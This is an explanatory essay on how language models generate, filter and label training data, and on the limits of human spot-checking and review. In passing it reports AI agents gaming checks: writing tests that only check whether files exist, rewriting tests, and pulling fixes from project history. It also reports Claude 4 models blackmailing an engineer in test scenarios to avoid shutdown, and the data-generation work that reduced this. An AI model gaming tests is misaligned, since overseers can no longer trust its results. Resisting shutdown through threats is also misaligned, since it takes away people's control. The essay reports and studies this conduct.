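# Language models as writers and filters of training data, and human review that only checks their suggestions

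## How models and people share the work of building a training set

A training set is the collection of examples a machine-learning system learns from. For a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word, it can range from trillions of words of web pages to a few thousand carefully prepared questions and answers. People used to supply nearly all of this data. Some wrote web pages for their own purposes, and others were paid to write and grade examples. Language models now do a large part of both jobs. They write text that other models learn from (generated data, also called synthetic data), and they serve as filters, automatic procedures that decide which data a developer keeps or drops and how much weight to give the rest. People are often left to check the models' work. *DALL* (2026), which presents a data-labelling system,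 describes people as increasingly validating or correcting a model's labels instead of producing all the labels themselves.

### What each stage of training consumes

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage needs a different kind of data.

Pre-training comes first and uses raw text. The developer collects web pages, books and code, removes menus and duplicates, and then adjusts the model's parameters to make each actual next token (a word or a piece of one) as probable as possible given the tokens before it. Formally, training maximises the sum, over every position in the text, of log P(next token | preceding tokens). Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at every position. The open model SmolLM3 was pre-trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues,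 2026).

A model fresh from pre-training continues text, which is different from answering a question. Fine-tuning closes much of that gap by training the model on pairs of requests and good responses, so that it learns to produce the response from the request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, using about 13,000 prompts at this stage and a team of about 40 contractors to write good responses.

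For preference training, the same contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score r. Training minimizes −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. In the last stage of this mostly human pipeline, the reward model did the grading instead of the contractors. The language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000 that had no human labels, and reinforcement learning shifted it towards responses that scored well.

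In mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the reward model with a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct without relying on the model that wrote it. For example, it may run a program's tests or compare a result with a known solution. A right answer receives a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1.

### One problem, from draft to training

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems written by people. In a paraphrase of one sample problem, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of the people have three sodas each, two have four, and one has five. How many sodas are left?

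The printed solution starts with 36 sodas. Three people at three each makes 9, and two people at four each makes 8. It then adds 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25 and concludes that 11 are left. The final 3 corresponds to nothing in the problem. Without it, the total is 22, so 14 sodas are left and the answer key is wrong.

A person wrote the item about Tina's party, but if a generator (the model that writes the data) had produced it word for word, it would have passed the filters in *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), an early pipeline for generating training data. The pipeline showed the generator eight existing tasks, six written by people and two by the model itself, and prompted it for new ones. The generator then wrote an input and an output for each new task. Simple filters dropped instructions that overlapped too heavily with one already in the pool, tasks of implausible length,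 and outputs that merely repeated the input.

It would pass some stricter filters too. A program that recomputes every sum would find no error, since 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 is 25. A judge model (a language model prompted to score outputs) might or might not notice the stray 3. Having several models solve the problem afresh and comparing their answers with the key is more likely to catch the error. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did this with samples from fifteen older test sets in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, and people inspected every question on which at least one model's answer differed from the official one. They put the share of faulty questions in GSM8K at about 5%. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated less than 2%, based on how often workers' answers agreed. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the later one includes questions that are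 ambiguous or contradict themselves (in one, a farm has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the second). The later figure is also a minimum, because no one inspected questions on which every model agreed with a wrong key.

Suppose the soda problem survives with 11 as its answer. Its effect depends on the training stage. In pre-training, it is one faulty document among billions. In fine-tuning, the model trains directly on the stray 3. When a verifier compares final answers, it penalizes a model that reasons correctly to 14 and rewards one that reaches 11 by mistake. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one solely by its final answer, so one wrong answer key could mislabel up to 100 solutions. They also point out that some solutions reach the right number through bad reasoning and are marked correct.

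### Four jobs for a person

A person can step in at several stages of this process, and at some stages they add more to what the models already had.

People contribute the most when they write the examples. The person who wrote the Tina's party problem chose its subject, difficulty, wording and method of solution, none of which came from a model. Cobbe and colleagues told their writers to explain as much of their work as possible, in their own style. Writing examples this way takes time and money, and people make mistakes, such as the stray 3.

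Giving independent labels means judging an item before or without seeing any machine suggestion. The generator supplies the soda problem, and a person solves it and writes down 14. Because the person never saw the machine's answer of 11, the disagreement is a useful sign that at least one answer is wrong and somebody should check. However, the person no longer chooses the questions, and generators tend to produce some kinds more than others. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model of 2020) wrote exercises in detecting grammatical errors, it usually produced sentences without any errors. Even if an annotator labels each of those sentences correctly, the set of exercises will still be unbalanced.

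When people review machine suggestions, they see a proposed answer and accept, correct or reject it. For the soda problem, the reviewer now sees the answer 11 and a solution that reads smoothly, with sums that work out. Some reviewers will redo the problem and others will approve the answer after a glance, but their approvals look identical afterwards. Reviewers can accept a wrong suggestion, which is called undercorrection, or reject a right one, which is called overcorrection.

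Reviewers correct some wrong suggestions but also spoil some right ones, so the effect of review depends on how often the generator errs. If e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, u the share of wrong ones that reviewers accept, and o the share of right ones that they spoil, the error rate after review is e·u + (1 − e)·o, assuming that reviewers fix every wrong answer they change properly. Suppose reviewers miss half of a generator's errors and spoil 2% of its correct answers. If the generator errs 10% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 6.8%. If it errs only 1% of the time, the same reviewers raise the error rate to about 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but in general, as generators improve, a fixed standard of reviewing removes fewer errors and can end up introducing more than it removes.

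The lightest job for a person is to write the generator's instructions, perhaps with a few seed examples, and inspect a sample of the output. In the Self-Instruct work, one author checked 200 items. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 58% had a correct output and 54% were sound in every part. Such a sample estimates the rates for the whole set to within about seven percentage points, but checking it corrects almost nothing. The full set held 52,445 instructions, so any particular one had roughly a 1 in 260 chance of being checked. Sampling can also miss rare faults entirely. If one item in a thousand has a dangerous flaw, a random sample of 200 will contain no example of it about 82% of the time. This kind of inspection is now ordinary practice. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed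 29 practitioners and experts, and the practitioners described most of their validation as "spot-checking" or "eyeballing".

### Reference labels, agreement and two biases

Developers test a model or a filter by comparing its output with reference labels, which everyone has decided to treat as correct. These are also called ground truth or gold labels. They can be wrong, as the soda problem shows. In another maths set, Vendrow and colleagues found a question that states there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are. The official answer is 2. Reference labels can also come from models. Kapania and colleagues cite research inside Google on a drift from human-labelled "golden" datasets to model-generated "silver" ones.

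People usually judge whether labels can be trusted by annotator agreement, the rate at which two people give the same item the same label. Agreement is seldom perfect, particularly on matters of taste. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models trained on groups of those contractors predicted the same groups' preferences with about 72% accuracy. When people disagree that often, a score far above the human rate would be suspicious.

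Agreement between annotators is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they judge independently. The builders of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences with grammatical labels, reported in 1993 that annotators agreed on 92.8% of word labels when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected the output of an automatic tagger. The builders saw this as a reason to prefer correcting, and many later projects copied them. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) suggest that two people who start from the same machine output may agree partly because both left it alone. They also found that automatic parsers scored higher against labels that people had made by correcting machine output than against labels made from scratch, and highest when the output was the parser's own.

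The proposed mechanism is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgment towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and a number from a colleague, or even an arbitrary one, can cause it. Suggestions from language models seem to have the same effect. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people a model's suggestions moved their labels towards the model's label distribution.

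Automation bias is the related tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that calls it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and distinguishes two kinds of error. A commission error is following bad advice, as when a reviewer approves 11 because the model gave 11. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when nobody rereads the question about the stalls because it passed the filter. The term also appears in European law. The European Commission's *Article 14* text of the AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers stay aware that they may over-rely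 on the output.

Anchoring and automation bias can affect the same reviewer at once, but they call for different remedies. Hiding the suggestion until the reviewer has answered removes the anchor. Automation bias also depends on how much the reviewer trusts the machine, and it can occur even when no suggestion is on the screen.

### How the work moved

People were correcting machine output decades before chatbots. In 2022, the work of writing examples and stating preferences began to shift from people to models. Early that year, the standard recipe for an instruction-following model was InstructGPT's, in which contractors wrote answers and ranked outputs. In December, Self-Instruct used a language model to expand 175 human-written tasks into 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

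The same month, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic did something similar for preferences in *Constitutional AI*. For each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, a model wrote two responses. A model then read the pair with one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and the probabilities it gave the two options became the preference label. Models also wrote about three quarters of the prompts. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, but for harmlessness they now mostly wrote only the principles and some of the prompts. Bai and colleagues expected this to make supervision more efficient, but warned that it meant further automating decisions and "quite possibly obscuring" them.

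Pipelines have since become far more elaborate, but the two questions those papers raised still matter. One is when generated and model-filtered data produce good models. Nearly half of the Self-Instruct items that the author inspected had some fault, yet training on the set raised GPT-3's word-overlap score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of InstructGPT's 40.8. Some of that gain was probably format, because the untrained model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should, but the model clearly learned something from flawed data. Experiments are needed to test whether that holds for harder skills, and to assess the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

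Human approval of a machine suggestion may also guarantee less than readers tend to assume. A person who checked a dataset may have seen the model's answer, 11, before working on Tina's problem, rather than solving it independently. Or they may have read 200 other items and never seen that problem.

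## How published pipelines generate training data

Self-Instruct produced roughly 52,000 tasks by showing a model a few examples and asking for more. Developers now want hundreds of millions of tasks, and this method fails at that scale because a model given the same request repeatedly writes similar text each time. Much of the engineering in recent pipelines goes into preventing this repetition.

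The most detailed public account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six open language models and the pipelines behind their training data. Four of the six trained on 22 trillion tokens of pre-training text. About 10 trillion of those tokens were generated by other language models, mostly GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download.

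### Solving, rewriting and inventing problems

The mathematics pipeline is the simplest. The team collected about 250 million problems and had the two models solve them. Each training document contains a problem, the model's reasoning and its answer, and the documents total 1.2 trillion tokens. The team then used rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing document in another style. GPT-OSS-120B turned the Qwen3 solutions into study guides and into dialogues, such as a debate or a conversation between two students. The rewrites total about 2 trillion tokens, more than twice the length of the solutions they came from.

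Computer programs produced over 80% of the problems, many by filling in templates, so the problems are less varied than their number suggests. When the team looked at the problems with the longest solutions, expecting them to be the hardest, it mostly found questions about whether some large number is prime. Such questions made up 4% of the collection but 70% of the GPT-OSS-120B solutions that ran over the length limit. The totals would not have shown this, and the team calls reading documents directly one of the most valuable things it did.

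In 8.1 million tutoring dialogues, one copy of GPT-OSS-120B played a student attempting a problem, while a second copy played a tutor that had the reference answer and questioned the student without revealing it. When the team set the tutor to reason less, the average number of student turns rose from fewer than two to 3.3. The team has not checked whether the extra turns come from the student correcting real mistakes or from the tutor failing to recognise correct answers.

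There was no comparable collection for programming, so a model had to invent the tasks. Each prompt in *K2-Horizon* combines one of 1,304 standard algorithms and data structures, 20 to 30 lines of real Python code as inspiration, and random settings of "diversity knobs". These are attributes of the prompt that vary independently, such as the task's difficulty or field.

Suppose the algorithm is binary search and there are only three knobs: two framings (fix a bug or write something new), three fields (banking, weather, chess) and two levels of difficulty. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 different prompts. A fourth knob, for whether to supply starter code, doubles the number to 24, and every further yes-or-no knob doubles it again. With the real settings the product grows very quickly:

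| Attribute | Number of values | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Framing (debugging, academic and so on) | 5 | 5 |
| Field of application | 90 | 450 |
| Twelve yes-or-no switches | 4,096 | 1.8 million |
| Precision, difficulty and style of constraints together | about 27 | 50.3 million |
| Algorithm or data structure | 1,304 | 6.6 × 10^10 |

(The 27 is what remains after dividing the published total of 50.3 million by the other factors.)

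The final figure, 66 billion, overstates the variety of the prompts. It counts a prompt that asks for type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function takes, as different from an otherwise identical prompt that doesn't. Without the twelve switches, only about 16 million combinations remain, far fewer than the 259 million tasks the team generated. The snippets of real code therefore matter a good deal, because they add settings and ideas that nobody had to list beforehand. The tasks do seem varied in their wording, since even those built on the same algorithm shared only about 1% of their five-word sequences. But the generator still had some repetitive habits, such as ending 73% of the tasks with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji, and the team had to strip that phrase out.

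### Grounding, and a test for repetition

In grounded generation, the pipeline retrieves real documents and the generator has to draw its facts from them. The K2 team built a search index over 994 million web documents that it had already scored for quality, then used a model to expand two public question sets into about 6 million questions. For each question, the index returned the eight best-matching documents, and GPT-OSS-120B used them to write texts of prescribed kinds, such as a legal memorandum, a lesson plan or an argument from first principles. This produced 1.1 billion documents, or roughly 180 per question. Grounding makes invented facts less likely, though a generator can still misread its sources.

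To measure variety, the team compressed the text and divided its original size by its compressed size. A compressor replaces repeated material with pointers to where it appeared before, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. In a hypothetical example, 100 megabytes that shrink to 25 have a ratio of 4, while a more repetitive 100 megabytes that shrink to 10 have a ratio of 10. The ratio rises slowly as more documents are compressed together, because there is more earlier text to point back to. In *K2-Horizon*, text from an early pipeline without search or knobs compressed noticeably more than natural text, suggesting less variety, while text from the final pipeline nearly matched the trend for natural text.

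Compression detects repeated wording much better than repeated ideas. A thousand versions of the soda problem, each with different names, drinks and wording, might compress almost as poorly as a thousand unrelated problems. The team treats the ratio as a proxy for redundancy in the text, to use alongside other checks on coverage and quality.

Repetitive prompts used to generate training data can visibly affect the trained model. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by the organisations SII and Xinxu AI on their model 801-30B, gives an example from one of two pilot runs. When the developers gave the pilot model only the heading "New Example:", it produced an endless series of nearly identical division problems, all solved in the same four steps. Software agents searched the training data for the pattern and traced it to a generation pipeline whose prompts were too similar.

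### The case for leaving solutions unchecked

The K2 team did not verify most of the solutions in its pre-training data. It did not compare the mathematical answers with reference answers or run the generated programs. It defends this policy with an argument about how pre-training works.

In pre-training, each token acts as the label for the text before it, so a solution of 8,000 tokens is 8,000 small training examples. If it ends in a five-token wrong answer, more than 99.9% of the labels may still be good. In the soda problem, the stray 3 is a bad label, but the sums that follow it are correct. A filter that throws out the whole document because 11 is wrong also throws out the valid steps. It also makes the data less varied, probably because the generator fails most often on unusual or difficult problems.

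The team set limits on the policy. It removes faults that spoil many tokens at once, such as solutions that break off halfway or get stuck in a loop. In the later stages of training, the team used both correct and incorrect attempts, with only occasional filtering for correctness, but it repeated the correct ones at the end, so it does put some value on correctness.

The argument is sound as bookkeeping, but it treats errors as ordinary label noise, which does little harm mainly when it is random. A model that sees enough examples can learn the underlying pattern despite random mistakes. But a generator's mistakes are often systematic. If it gets a theorem wrong, it may repeat the same error in thousands of documents, and those documents consistently train the new model on that error. *K2-Horizon* itself describes a seemingly harmless quirk shared by two of the generators used for later training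 stages. They often referred to a "desired oververbosity" setting that no one had given them. In one snapshot of the data, 9.2% of examples contained such a reference, and the team now rejects them.

Counting every token equally is also questionable. Someone who asks how many sodas are left wants the number, so it matters more than the other tokens. And a solution that starts with the wrong method can run for thousands of tokens, each following correctly from the last, without addressing the problem. Few of its tokens are wrong, but training on it still teaches the model to use that method where it doesn't apply.

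The K2 team had a related problem with 2.3 million recordings of a coding agent at work. In every one, the project's files were in a folder called /workspace, and the trained model kept looking there even when the files were somewhere else. Tasks that didn't state the folder took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%. The team later varied the folder's location. Checking answers would not have caught the problem, since the agent's commands were right for the folder it was in. Training data can therefore be harmful even when nearly all the labels are correct.

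The argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, where one verdict on the outcome rewards or penalises the whole solution, so the team does use verifiers there. For coding tasks, it accepted a set of tests only if they failed on the original code and passed once the known fix was in place. The agent writing the tests could easily cheat this check, and in early runs it often did, for example with a script that checked whether the files of the fix existed but never ran the program. The team added automatic checks for such tricks, but agents found ways around them, so a judge model now reads the tests as well.

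### From pull request to agent trajectory

The 801-30B developers applied stricter checks. Their main generated data are trajectories, complete records of an agent's reasoning, the commands it ran and their results as it worked on a task. They make these from pull requests, which are programmers' proposals to change a software project and usually include a description and the changed code.

The developers started with 260,000 pull requests. To turn a pull request into a task for an agent, the pipeline needs a working copy of the project as it was before the change, a written instruction, and tests that determine whether the agent succeeded. *No Second Run* describes how easily these parts become inconsistent. For example, a test may require a function name that the instruction doesn't mention, so a correct solution fails. Agents inspected the projects, looked for mismatches and revised the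 tasks. Each task had to pass several checks, including the common requirement that its tests fail on the old code and pass on the accepted change. The pipeline also removed the accepted change and the project's history so that agents couldn't look up the answer. About 220,000 tasks remained.

Small and medium-sized open models then attempted each of the 220,000 tasks in nine harnesses, the programs that connect a model to files and a command line. That makes about 2 million runs. The developers kept 1.1 million of them, averaging 91,000 tokens each, or just over 100 billion tokens in total.

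The developers list many ways a run can pass its tests without solving the task. An agent might recover the accepted fix from leftover files in the project's history, install a newer version of the software that already includes it, or rewrite the tests. Other agents scan the trajectories for this behaviour and pass suspicious ones to people for review or send the task back for rebuilding. People therefore review only the cases that a model has already marked as doubtful, and a trick that the scanning agents don't recognise goes straight into the training data.

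The 2.3 million K2 recordings with the /workspace problem also came from pull requests, but the team kept them without verifying the solutions. Instead, it tried to prevent errors by giving the agent more hints when the original change was large. The two reports appeared in the same month and describe opposite policies for nearly the same source. We can't tell which policy is better by comparing the finished models, because the models differ in almost everything else.

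Both approaches are also limited because a recording of a model at work is at best as good as that model. The K2 team gets around this by changing what goes into the recording. To make questions about long documents, for example, it shows the generator only a few short passages and has it write a question that they fully answer, along with the answer. The pipeline then replaces the passages with the whole document, which can run to 512,000 tokens, so the new model learns to search a long text for an answer that the generator found in a few passages.

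For hard coding tasks, the team added an "advisor", a model that can see the known solution and hidden tests and prompts an agent to recheck its work when it is about to submit a faulty solution. Without the advisor, the agent solved 54% of about 169,000 tasks. After the failures were rerun with the advisor, the share solved rose to 73%, although a second attempt without advice would probably have solved some of those tasks too.

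### A corpus grown from Wikipedia

*It's All Training* (2026), published in September by the company PleIAs and several universities, drops web crawls entirely. Its corpus, SYNTH, holds almost 80 billion tokens generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The paper also merges the usual training stages into one.

The method starts with a passage, and a small model writes a question about it, following sampled attributes such as the kind of question, its complexity and who is supposed to be asking. A second small model receives the question, the passage and a related passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes its reasoning and an answer. The pipeline does this 100 times for each passage. Both small models were trained on the output of a larger one. Because the generated documents already have the form of questions, reasoning and answers, a model trained on them can respond to users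 without separate fine-tuning.

This pipeline has far fewer settings to vary than the K2 pipeline. Within one language, the published attributes allow 6 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 648 combinations, so most of the variety has to come from the passages. The developers trained a dedicated question writer because their first attempt, prompting a single large model with rotating instructions, produced a narrow range of phrasings.

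The pipeline makes 20% of its questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model that sees only confident answers learns to answer everything. The effect shows in the developers' largest model, which declined to answer about 20% of subjects from the seed articles and 67% of subjects from elsewhere. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims about seed subjects were correct, compared with 62% for outside subjects. A web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters declined only 7% of the outside subjects and was right 81% of the time, presumably because its training data covered them. Choosing the articles gives developers close control over what the model knows, but also limits its knowledge.

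*It's All Training* includes a fairly well-controlled comparison of training data. The developers trained three models of 600 million parameters that differed only in their pre-training text: SYNTH, English Wikipedia, or educational PDFs from the web. They then trained the second and third further on answering questions, because without this neither produced valid multiple-choice answers. The SYNTH model still scored 16 to 17 points higher than the others on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. These large gaps reflect more than the difference between generated and natural text. The SYNTH model also gained abilities from the larger models that helped write its data, and it practised answering questions throughout training, while the other two had about 100 million tokens of practice at the end.

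### Data meant to shape conduct

Developers also generate data to change how a model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic that followed the finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first tried training on similar situations. They had Claude generate scenarios that offered the assistant an unethical way to reach its goal, and used a judge model to keep about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct across three such tests only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. The new responses tended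 to explain the values behind the refusal, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

The assistant always did the right thing in both sets, but its reasoning improved. This fits the K2 team's view that the outcome is a small part of what a model learns from a document. It also suggests that a filter that checks only the outcome can let through data that barely work.

A different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, did better with far less text. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. The pipeline starts from Claude's constitution, which Anthropic describes as its vision for the model's values and behaviour. Claude derives principles from it, invents scenarios, drafts the user's message and revises the message to sound more like a person wrote it.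 Claude then answers the message with part of the constitution in its instructions, and a new instance of Claude, given the relevant section, rewrites the answer.

Kutasov and colleagues reached a misconduct rate of roughly 1% by training on 3 million tokens of such advice, matching the result of training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the tests. The advice also improved scores on a broader assessment of behaviour, which training on the test-like scenarios had barely improved. This makes it more likely that the model learned something general.

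They also removed steps from the pipeline one at a time, which few developers do. When they skipped revising the user's message, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewriting of the answer, it was 19%, close to where the model had started, so nearly all of the benefit depended on that step. No verifier can confirm that advice is wise, and Claude both wrote and improved the answers, so a flaw that Claude doesn't recognize could remain after every step.

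The researchers also tried stories and documents, including fiction about AI systems that behave admirably. To keep these varied, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes and wrote several documents for each. A fresh instance then edited them. Unlike the K2 knobs, most of these categories came from the model. The researchers still had to ban names that turned up too often, such as Chen and Sarah. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and gains from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't know what makes the stories work. They designed many of them to portray psychological health, but concede that any stories about kind, ethical AI might work equally well.

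### What developers' reports can establish

Reports like these are good evidence of what developers do. The K2 team released most of its own training data, its code and hundreds of intermediate versions of its models, so outsiders can check much of the team's description and run their own experiments.

It is much harder to learn from published pipelines why a model turned out well. Between the first pilot and the main run of 801-30B, the average score on 22 tests rose from 47.8 to 56.8 with the same amount of training. *No Second Run* attributes this to the combined changes in data and training settings, because the developers made them together. Separating their effects would have meant repeating runs that take weeks or months. The K2 team likewise credits new and diverse data with its largest gains, but no one can determine from the finished models how much came from the knobs, the grounding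 or the volume of text.

Developers can isolate a cause when training takes little compute. For example, they can remove a step from the pipeline for a 3-million-token dataset, or retrain a small model without its reasoning traces. The SYNTH developers did the latter, and multiple-choice scores hardly changed while open-ended scores fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. It is uncertain whether such results hold for much larger models. The K2 team found that the data mix that did best in its small trials was the one it predicted would do worst at 32 billion parameters.

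*It's All Training* notes that many closed laboratories build their own generated datasets and that none of these are public. Kutasov and colleagues are unusually open about their method, and print several of their prompts and one randomly chosen piece of advice. They also warn that other organisations may find that details matter "in ways we haven't documented".

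## How published pipelines filter and label data

Developers usually have more text than they want to train on, whether it comes from a model or from the web, so they filter it. The share they remove varies widely. A filter for educational content reduces FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes several rounds of checks on reasoning data, each of which removed at most 1% of most datasets.

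Four kinds of filter do most of this work, and developers often chain them together:

| Filter | Input | Output | Usual threshold | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled classifier | A web page | A number, such as 0 to 5 | A fixed cut-off, such as 3 | Passes pages that merely look like good ones |
| Judge model | An answer or record, plus written criteria | Scores, or a choice between two answers | A minimum score, or a rule combining several | Makes the same mistakes as the generator |
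| Rejection sampling | Several answers to one question | The answers that pass a check | A correct final answer | Keeps lucky guesses and loses hard questions |
| Execution or proof checking | A program or formal proof | Pass or fail | Every test or step passes | The tests or the formal statement don't capture the task |

### Training a small model to score the web

Running a large model over every page of a web crawl costs too much, so developers have it label a sample, then train a much smaller model to predict its labels. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a version that many later projects have used or copied. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt instructed it to add up points for separate criteria and to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such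 as research abstracts.

The FineWeb developers then converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers x that represents its content, and scored it with a linear formula, score = w·x + b. They chose the weights w and the constant b to match Llama's scores on 410,000 of the pages. A page stays in the dataset if its score rounds to 3 or more. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of GPU time.

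On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 82%. Llama's scores were the reference labels, so this measures how well the small model imitates the large one. F1 combines precision P (the share of kept pages that qualify) and recall R (the share of qualifying pages that the filter keeps) as 2PR/(P + R). If both were 82%, Llama would have scored nearly one in five of the kept pages below the cutoff.

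The developers also had evidence that didn't depend on Llama's scores. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of the filtered text, and it scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, against 46% for a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 37% against 33%. The filter clearly helps on tests of this kind, but it also raises the share of pages about education and history and lowers the share about business, entertainment and travel, which could hurt a model meant for those subjects.

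The method has spread well beyond English. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese models, used Qwen2.5-32B to label 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity, then trained small classifiers on the labels. In *Multilingual Data Filtering using Synthetic Data from Large Language Models*, Waldendorf, Haddow and colleagues (2025) extended the method to languages that the labelling model doesn't officially support, and found that it still worked for selecting translation data.

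### Three classifiers and a maximum

The K2 team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three small classifiers: the FineWeb classifier just described, ELI5 (named after a Reddit forum for simple explanations) and PreSelect. ELI5 and PreSelect use fastText, a very fast method that scores a text from its words and short phrases. In *K2-Horizon*, fixed thresholds convert each classifier's score to a bucket number from 0 to 19, and a document's highest bucket number determines its quality tier.

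Taking the maximum gives very different results from taking an average. Suppose a chatty forum answer about why bread rises lands in bucket 19 for ELI5, 6 for FineWeb and 5 for PreSelect. Its maximum of 19 puts it in the High tier, but its average of 10 would put it in Medium-Low. A dry but sound encyclopedia page in bucket 17 for all three classifiers is Medium by either method, which places it two tiers below the bread answer by maximum but one tier above it by average.

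The maximum also moves documents upwards in bulk. The K2 team took the method from Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, who set the buckets so that each held about 5% of documents for each classifier. With buckets of that size, if three classifiers always agreed, 5% of documents would end up in the top tier. If their scores were unrelated, the share with at least one 19 would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The same reasoning gives the other tiers:

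| Tier | Highest bucket | Documents (millions) | Actual share | If classifiers always agreed | If scores were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 947 | 12.2% | 5% | 14.3% |
| Medium-High | 18 | 771 | 9.9% | 5% | 12.8% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 3,323 | 42.9% | 30% | 51.3% |
| Medium-Low | 7–11 | 1,699 | 21.9% | 25% | 17.3% |
| Low | 0–6 | 1,011 | 13.0% | 35% | 4.3% |

The last two columns are approximate, because the K2 thresholds may not put exactly 5% in each bucket. Still, the actual share in the High tier is much closer to what unrelated scores would produce, which suggests the classifiers disagree a lot about which pages are best. Su and colleagues measured the overlap directly for the FineWeb classifier and one trained partly on ELI5 posts. Of the pages in one web crawl that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both chose only 10.1%.

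This disagreement helps a developer who is short of good text, but it also lets in more poor text. In an example with invented error rates, three classifiers make independent errors, and each puts 40% of good pages and 2% of poor ones in its top bucket. Taking the highest of the three scores selects 78% of the good pages and 5.9% of the poor ones. If one page in ten is good, poor pages make up 31% of what a single classifier selects and 40% of what the maximum selects. Adding a fourth classifier could raise a document's tier but never lower it, so one badly flawed classifier can let in a lot of junk.

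Su and colleagues had reason to accept that trade. Using the highest score from three classifiers, they labelled 25% of the tokens as high quality, against 8% to 14% with a single classifier. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on the pages that each method rated highly. The model trained on the combined method's selection averaged 59.4 across ten tests, while the others averaged 58.0 to 59.0. The differences in score are small, but about twice as much text without a visible loss is valuable for long training runs. They had the resources to try only one way of combining scores, so they did not test whether an average would have done better.

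They also based the tiers partly on how well each bucket worked as training data. They continued training a partly trained model with each bucket in turn making up 34% of the data, then grouped the buckets into tiers by the resulting test scores. The K2 team used the same boundaries with different classifiers, so those tests support its tiers only loosely. The team labeled each document with its tier, topic and format, and selected training data by querying these labels, so a low tier doesn't automatically remove a document.

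### Judges that read the whole item

Judge models cost far more per item than distilled classifiers, so developers use them on smaller collections. The K2 team used one on coding tasks that had passed automatic checks. An agent attempted each task, and the judge model used the record of the attempt to score the task on five aspects, such as whether any software was missing. The judge could lower a score only after identifying one of 18 known faults in the record. A fixed rule turned the scores into a decision to keep, downweight or reject each task. Of about 64,000 tasks that had passed validation, 38,000 rated high enough for reinforcement learning.

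A judge is more useful when its mistakes differ from the generator's. In a *K2-Horizon* pipeline for questions about long documents, the code therefore requires the judge to be from a different model family than the answering model. On runs with a tight deadline, however, the team accepted an answer if it agreed with the question-writing model's answer. The team recorded which check each item had passed, so later users can at least separate them. For tasks on live websites, the team kept 45,000 recordings in which the agent judged its own attempt successful. An agent that misreads a request may well misread it again when evaluating its work.

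### Drawing several answers and keeping those that pass

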